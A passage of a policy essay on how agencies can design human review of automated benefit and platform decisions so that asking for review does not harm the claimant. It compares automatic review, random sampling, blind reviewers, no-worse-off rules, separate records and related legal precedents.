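A person may request review repeatedly because the software keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the claimant's brother stays on the register, so the model flags her every month from March to August, and she requests a review each time and wins all six. An agency that only counted requests would treat her the same as someone who had sent the same hopeless letter six times, although the agency caused all six of her requests.

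Earlier successes should at least protect a person from limits on her next request. Article 23 partly provides this protection by requiring platforms to consider the share of a person's complaints that were baseless, as well as the number. Someone with four baseless complaints out of 40 has a much better record than someone with four out of five.

Earlier failed reviews are less informative than they look, because the agency's own reviewers decide who wins. Suppose a review corrects a wrong flag 70 percent of the time. If the results are independent, 2.7 percent of wrongly flagged people will lose three reviews in a row, or 270 in 10,000. The true figure could be much higher, because someone who lacks a lease for her brother in March will probably still lack one in June and lose again for the same reason. Counting only manifestly unfounded requests would protect most of these people.

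Past successes should not count in the decision itself. The claimant was right about her brother in March, but he could have moved in by October. And if a good record helped people, someone who had won twice might not ask for a review of a third decision she was unsure of, for fear of spoiling her record. The agency should keep its reviewer's finding that the brother lived elsewhere in March, and look for evidence that this has changed before it suspends her payment again. If it had done so in April, she would not have needed the other five reviews.

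The boundary needs an exception for what people do while making a request. If a claimant supported an earlier request with a forged lease, the agency can reasonably distrust the next lease she sends. The agency would be holding the forgery against her, as it could if she had sent the forged lease with her original application. The mere fact that she has asked before gives it no comparable reason to distrust her.

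## How can a review right be designed so that using it costs nothing?

An agency can make requesting a review less risky by changing who gets one, what the reviewer knows, what the review may change, or where the agency keeps the record. The eight designs below differ in how fully they close the three routes to harm.

| Design | Reviewer's inference | Later use of the record | Retaliation and extra burdens |
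|---|---|---|---|
| Review every adverse decision | Closes it | Closes it | Mostly closes it |
| Add random cases to the queue | Weakens it | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Hide the request from the reviewer | Closes it if the hiding works | No effect | Stops the reviewer only |
| No-worse-off rule | No effect | No effect | Prevents a harsher outcome |
| Separate record of requests | No effect | Mostly closes it | Hides the request from other officials |
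| Requests without reasons or through others | Weakens it | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Suspend the outcome during review | May make it worse | No effect | Removes the loss of income |
| Publish later outcomes | May expose it | May expose it | May expose it |

Automatic review comes closest to removing the penalty, because claimants don't have to make a request that others could interpret, store or resent. But it is also the most expensive design, and it can fail badly when reviewers are short of time.

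### Reviewing every adverse decision

California law sends every death sentence to the state's highest court on appeal, whether or not the prisoner asks. Review is partly automatic in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. A patient whose private Medicare plan refuses a treatment must ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan still refuses, it must send the file to an independent reviewer without the patient asking again, so the second review reveals nothing about how confident or stubborn the patient is.

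Asking everyone for their side before the decision has a similar effect. Lyons and colleagues describe good practice in Australian administrative law as warning people that a decision is likely to go against them and letting them respond. The housing benefit agency could write to every flagged claimant about the second adult before stopping any payment. The claimant would then send her brother's lease in reply, without having to challenge anything.

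Reviewing everybody takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a full review takes three hours and corrects 70 percent of wrong flags. In the example where fear keeps innocent claimants away, 120 of the 1,000 flagged claimants ask for a review, and 80 of those are innocent. Reviewing the 120 cases takes 360 hours and restores payments to 56 innocent people. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 3,000 hours and restore payments to 560.

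If the agency gets no extra staff, its 360 hours allow about 22 minutes per case. Suppose these hurried reviews correct only one wrong flag in ten. They still restore 80 payments, more than the 56 under the old system. But for an innocent claimant who would have asked for a review anyway, the chance of a correction falls from 70 percent to 10 percent. The agency could let her request a fuller review afterwards, but then she would again have to make a request, which automatic review was meant to make unnecessary.

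#### Rubber-stamping

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that a nominal human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

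Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

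People may rarely disagree with software because they defer to it or because it is usually right. An experiment can distinguish these explanations by including wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

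Other studies have found less deference to algorithms. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault caused software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff, who could also draw on the call itself and other records, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

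Reviewers seem to do better when they have information the software lacked and time to use it. A reviewer with 22 minutes and a file containing little beyond the register has neither.

An agency can test its reviewers by planting files that it knows the software got wrong. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally adding a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the software is a cruder test. Staney reports that Colorado's adopted rules accept a decision that went against the software as evidence of independent judgment, but a reviewer could produce that evidence by reversing every tenth flag without reading the file. The count can still reveal a serious failure. If thorough checks have shown that only 200 of 1,000 flagged claimants are fraudulent, a reviewer who confirms 900 flags must be wrong about at least 700.

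Automatic review may also take away people's legal rights. California's rules on automated decisions already exclude systems whose output a qualified human reviews. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that an organisation in Colorado might be able to argue that its software does not materially influence decisions if staff independently review every output. If that argument succeeded, people the organisation turned down would lose their right to an explanation and a second review. The loss would matter far more if the first review had lasted a few seconds than if it had been careful.

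### Adding random cases to the queue

An agency that cannot review everyone can add a random sample of people who did not ask for a review to the queue, without marking who asked. Suppose 120 people ask and 40 of them are fraudulent. A reviewer who knows that everyone in her queue asked will expect fraud in a third of the cases. Another 880 people did not ask, and 160 of them are fraudulent. Adding a random quarter of this group brings in 220 files, 40 of them fraudulent, and lowers the share of fraud in the queue to 23.5 percent (80 of 340).

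| Share of non-askers added | Files in the queue | Hours of review | Fraudulent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 360 | 33.3% |
| A tenth | 208 | 624 | 26.9% |
| A quarter | 340 | 1,020 | 23.5% |
| Half | 560 | 1,680 | 21.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20.0% |

The share falls most with the first reviews added for people who did not ask for one. Reviewing a tenth of these people takes 264 hours and lowers the share by more than six percentage points, while going from half of them to all takes another 1,320 hours and lowers it by less than one and a half points.

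The extra reviews also correct mistakes. In this example, 82 percent of the people who did not ask for a review are innocent, compared with 67 percent of those who did. If reviews of both groups were equally accurate, the agency would correct one wrong flag for every 5.2 hours spent on random files and one for every 6.4 hours spent on requested ones. Reviews of the random files would probably be less accurate, because people who did not ask have sent no lease. If reviewers corrected fewer than 57 percent of the wrong flags in the random files, they would correct fewer per hour there than in the requested ones.

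SNAP, the US food assistance programme, already requires states to recheck random samples of cases, including refusals and terminations, to measure error rates. The reviewers know they are working on a sample, so the checks do not disguise anyone's request for review. But they do show that a benefits agency can review random cases routinely.

A mixed queue also makes the records less revealing. Even if a later fraud model picks up a second handler's code or a six-week delay, the same traces will be in the files of 220 people who never asked for a review. However, people among those 220 who had accepted the outcome may now have to answer questions about their bank accounts. The design also depends on reviewers being unable to tell the files apart, which is hard when only some of them contain a letter of complaint.

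### A reviewer who does not know who asked

Fingerprint examiners have faced a similar problem. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner had already made it.

Dror, Charlton and Péron used this error in an experiment reported in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in earlier casework, and said it was the FBI's mistaken pair. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The sample was very small, but the examiners were judging the same prints as before. The FBI has since introduced blind verification for some cases, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

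A benefits agency would have to hide the request for review from the second reviewer so that she can't draw an inference from it, and hide the software's flag so that it is harder for her to defer to the software. But if every file in her queue has a flag, she will know the first result without seeing it. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in claims that the software approved. Adding one for each of the 340 files in the mixed queue would double the work, and some people whose claims had caused no concern would face a review.

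Hiding the request can also hide the reason for it. A reviewer who sees the register without the claimant's explanation will count two adults and confirm the suspension. A colleague could remove the claimant's letter and leave the lease in the file, but the reviewer could still infer from the lease that somebody objected. The agency could avoid this by asking everyone in the queue for the same papers, though that would make more work for people who never wanted a review.

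A less demanding compromise is to change the order in which the reviewer sees the information. She would read the register and the lease, write down a provisional decision, and only then see the request and the flag. If she changed her mind, she would have to explain why. Some forensic laboratories use a version of this, called sequential unmasking. The reviewer could still draw the inference, but an auditor would have two decisions to compare.

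None of this stops other staff from retaliating. The official who receives the letter still knows who sent it, even if the reviewer doesn't.

### Colorado's standards for reviewers

Colorado's rules are meant to make the reviewer independent, but they do not require anyone to hide the request. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The more serious the outcome, the better the reviewer has to understand the subject. Senior managers may not steer the decision, and the organisation has to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision software may not assist in the review.

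According to Staney, the adopted version keeps the ban on help from AI, gives organisations ten days to confirm a request and requires them to finish the review within 45 days. The wording of the other standards may have changed since August.

Business groups have objected to several of these standards. In *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, argues that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter rather than organisational separation. Separation is harder for small organisations, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's act applies regardless of size. A landlord with one employee may have nobody else to ask, though the words "whenever feasible" would probably excuse him. The objection is weaker for a large agency, because a reviewer from the team that raised the flag has her own decision to defend.

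Crenshaw reasonably complains that the department published no estimate of what compliance would cost. Neither side can tell whether separate reviewers are worth the money without knowing how much they cost and how many more errors they correct.

The August draft told reviewers to consider the person's request and circumstances before choosing the kind of review that could change the outcome. If someone suspects a malfunction, the reviewer may need to check the software. If the software lacked important information, the reviewer would probably need to read the new evidence. Choosing the review this way makes it more useful, but the reviewer has to know who asked and why. The standards protect the reviewer from her managers and from the influence of other software, but they do not limit what she may infer from the request.

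The draft also permitted reviews that don't examine the evidence. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the cut-off. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and may stop there. Lyons and colleagues describe a related distinction in Australian law between merits review, which examines the facts and can replace the decision, and judicial review, which considers only whether the process was lawful. If a benefits agency reviewed decisions as the shop does, it would confirm that its software had correctly counted the adults on the register and leave the claimant without rent money.

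### A no-worse-off rule

Lawyers have long worried that an appeal can leave the person who brings it worse off. The Roman jurist Ulpian observed in the early third century that appeals sometimes change good judgments for the worse. Later lawyers took the term *reformatio in peius* from his words, and it now means a result that is worse for the person who appealed.

German criminal procedure forbids a harsher sentence if only the defendant appealed, or if the prosecutor appealed on his behalf. The Nazi government abolished this protection in 1935, and West Germany restored it in 1950. In England, until 1966, a prisoner who appealed against his sentence risked a longer one. Now the Court of Appeal cannot treat him more severely overall than the lower court did.

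The US Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008). Michael Greenlaw had appealed against a sentence of 442 months. The appeal court found that the trial judge had made his sentence for a firearms offence 15 years too short, and it added the 15 years although the government had not appealed. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court could not lengthen the sentence on its own initiative. *Pearce* gives less protection, since it allows a longer sentence after a retrial if the judge has good reasons.

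People who challenge administrative decisions often have even less protection. British tribunals that hear benefit appeals can lower an award as well as raise it. A German tax office that receives an objection may increase the bill, but it must first warn the taxpayer, explain why and let him respond. He can generally avoid the increase by withdrawing his objection. Colorado's act allows a reviewer to modify a decision, and the August draft did not rule out a modification that leaves the person worse off.

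Under a no-worse-off rule, the agency could not use the small cash payments in the housing benefit claimant's bank statements as a reason to add a demand for repayment. Like *Pearce*, the rule would not stop a suspicious reviewer from confirming the suspension.

Under this rule, the agency would have to ignore some real debts. Suppose reviews of the 120 people who asked revealed an extra €5,000 of overpayments in each of ten cases. The rule would cost the agency €50,000 if it could never act on what it found. But if the agency could immediately open a new case using the same bank statements, the rule would do little to protect the claimant. One compromise is to allow a new case only when the agency has evidence from another source, with an exception for serious fraud.

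A rule against lengthening sentences on appeal may not prevent other penalties. England's Court of Appeal cannot lengthen a prisoner's sentence, but if the appeal is hopeless, it can order that some of the time the prisoner spent in custody while appealing will not count towards the sentence.

#### How suspicion moves to people who do not ask

A reviewer who lets a request count in someone's favour but never against her will underestimate fraud, although this rule may seem fairer. In the earlier example with little fear, 360 people ask for a review and 11 percent of them are fraudulent, compared with 25 percent of the 640 who don't ask. If the reviewer gives people credit for asking but assumes that everyone else matches the overall average of 20 percent, she expects 40 frauds among those who asked and 128 among the rest. Her total is 168, but there are 200.

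Thorough checks would find the other 32 among people who did not ask. Once the reviewer or her software took this into account, anyone who stayed silent would be rated less favorably. The benefit to people who ask would therefore harm people who don't, including someone whose letter went to an old address.

A no-worse-off rule can have the same effect by making requests safer. Suppose the rule leads 720 of the 800 innocent claimants and 100 of the 200 fraudulent ones to ask for a review. Of the 180 who don't ask, 100 are fraudulent, or 56 percent. The other 80 are innocent but now look more likely to be guilty than not, even if the rule worked as intended for everyone who asked.

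The agency could also forbid its reviewers to infer anything from a claimant's decision not to request a review, but that is as hard to enforce as the ban on inferring anything from a request. Reviewing a random sample of the claimants who made no request gives at least some of them a chance to show that any suspicion raised by their silence is wrong.

### Keeping requests in a separate record

England's National Health Service tells staff to keep patients' complaints in files separate from the clinical record. A doctor treating a patient should not learn from the record that the patient complained about a nurse. American disability law similarly requires employers to keep workers' medical information separate from ordinary personnel files.

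A benefits agency could store the review request, its date and the claimant's letter in a system that its scoring and training software cannot read. The main file would keep the lease and any corrected facts. Separating the records would prevent the fraud model from using the request directly and officials who handle the claimant's other benefits from coming across it. The agency would still have to deal with proxies for the request, such as the second handler's code. The reviewer would still know about the request because she needs it to do her job.

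Separating review records from the main file can go too far. The finding that the brother lived elsewhere has to stay in the main file to prevent another flag the next month, even though it suggests that somebody reviewed the case. The entry would reveal less if random reviews regularly produced similar ones for people who had not asked for a review.

Auditors also need a way to link the two records to check whether people who ask for a review are treated worse. But an official who wants a more accurate fraud model could use the same link, so the agency needs to control who may use it and log each use.

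Colorado's August draft included two narrower protections. If an organisation collected data to confirm a person's identity, it could use the data only for that purpose and had to delete it as soon as practical. It also could not require people to identify themselves before telling them which software it had used and what types and sources of data went into it. The claimant could therefore find out whether a challenge was worth making before the agency knew she was considering one.

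### Requests without reasons, or through somebody else

A claimant who requests a review by ticking a box gives the reviewer less to interpret than one who has to write a letter and sends three angry pages. An agency also loses little by letting people opt out without giving reasons. For example, an airport officer can check a licence by eye without knowing why the passenger declined the camera.

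Reasons matter more in a review. Colorado's August draft required organisations to let people explain their request and send evidence, but did not require people to do either. The reviewer would choose the type of review based partly on the request, so someone who gave no explanation might get only a check that the software was working. If the claimant did this, she would keep her family's separation private, but the reviewer would not learn that her brother lived elsewhere.

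One provision of the draft would have pushed people into requesting reviews they might not need. If an organisation turned somebody down because information was missing, it had to tell her what was missing, but it did not have to accept the papers until she formally requested human review. A job applicant who had forgotten to attach a licence would therefore have to challenge the decision in order to submit the licence. Accepting late papers without a request would be less work for everyone and would leave no challenge on her record.

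Another way to hide a person's choice is to have somebody else request the review. If a drivers' union requests reviews for all 50 members whose accounts a platform has suspended, the platform cannot tell which of them would have requested one on their own. This pooling works only if the union includes every suspended member. If it selects the members with the best evidence, its requests become a sign of a good case, and drivers who ask without the union look worse.

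An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can sometimes raise a problem without naming anyone. Lyons and colleagues point out that Australia's ombudsman can investigate systemic faults that may not show up in individual cases. The ombudsman could ask the benefits agency how often a relative's registration leads to a suspension, and the agency might correct the software for everybody. But if the claimant needs her own payment back this week, someone has to tell the agency who she is. She is unlikely to have a union, and an ombudsman's investigation can take far longer than her landlord will wait for the rent.

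### Suspending the outcome during the review

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because people in desperate need could not wait until afterwards. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits do not depend on financial need. The housing benefit claimant's situation is closer to *Goldberg*, because she needs the money for rent.

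SIFMA argued that the Colorado draft's rule on pausing an outcome during a review exceeded the department's authority under the act. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, by master's student Kerry Thornhill, summarises an opposing comment that asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

Suspending the decision during a review removes one of the largest burdens of asking, but it can make the reviewer more suspicious. Suppose the benefit is €800 a month and reviews take 45 days, so continued payment is worth about €1,200. If this leads 160 of the 200 fraudulent claimants to ask, and the same 80 innocent people ask as before, the fraudulent share of those asking rises from one third to two thirds. Continued payment should attract innocent people too. If 400 of them ask, the fraudulent share falls to 29 percent, but nobody can know in advance how each group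 will respond.

The agency can avoid this problem by continuing to pay everyone it flags until it has reviewed their case, whether or not they ask for a review. In the example, it would pay €240,000 to fraudulent claimants, some of which it may recover, and €960,000 to innocent ones who would otherwise have gone without. This works only if the agency reviews every case, because payments to people who never ask would otherwise have no end date.

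Having to repay benefits can also make asking for a review cost money. A household that keeps receiving SNAP benefits during an appeal generally has to repay them if it loses. A claimant who sees a 30 percent chance of losing her review would owe €360 on average. An honest claimant whose brother has no lease may think she is much more likely to lose and decide not to ask. The agency could waive repayment when someone asked in good faith, but it would then have to judge her honesty after she had lost.

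Some decisions cannot safely be suspended during a review. A ride-hailing platform with strong evidence that a driver assaulted someone should not let him keep carrying passengers for 45 days, but it could pay him for that time and recover the money if the accusation proves true.

### Publishing what happens to people who ask

Large platforms in the EU already publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to handle them and how many decisions they reverse. California requires businesses that handle the data of ten million or more residents to publish counts of certain privacy requests and their response times. These figures don't cover what later happens to the people who made the complaints or requests, so they would not show whether a driver who won his review then got fewer jobs.

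A year later, an agency could publish how many people it had flagged again or inspected, both among those who asked for a review and among those who didn't. With only 120 requests, the result would be hard to interpret. If the agency flagged 10 percent of the other claimants again, about 12 repeat flags among the 120 would be normal, and 17 could easily be chance. A small agency would have to combine several years of data.

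The two groups may also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the request. A claimant whose brother stays on the register is more likely both to ask for a review and to face another flag. To isolate the effect of asking, the agency could send a random half of flagged claimants an extra letter encouraging them to ask, then compare everyone who got the letter with everyone who did not. Suppose the letter raises the share who ask from 12 to 32 percent, and the share with another flag a year later from 10 to 11 percent. If the letter affects later flags only by leading people to ask, then asking raised the chance of another flag by about five percentage points (1 divided by 0.20) for those who asked because of the letter. To detect the one-point difference between the halves reliably, the agency would need about 15,000 people in each.

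Publishing the comparison does not itself protect anyone. Frightened claimants might ask for a review if the figure is reassuring, but a bad figure could scare away more innocent people and make the remaining requests look more suspicious until the agency fixed the cause. The comparison should cover delays and demands for documents as well as flags, because an agency could flag people who had asked for a review as often as everyone else and still make them wait three weeks longer for every later decision.
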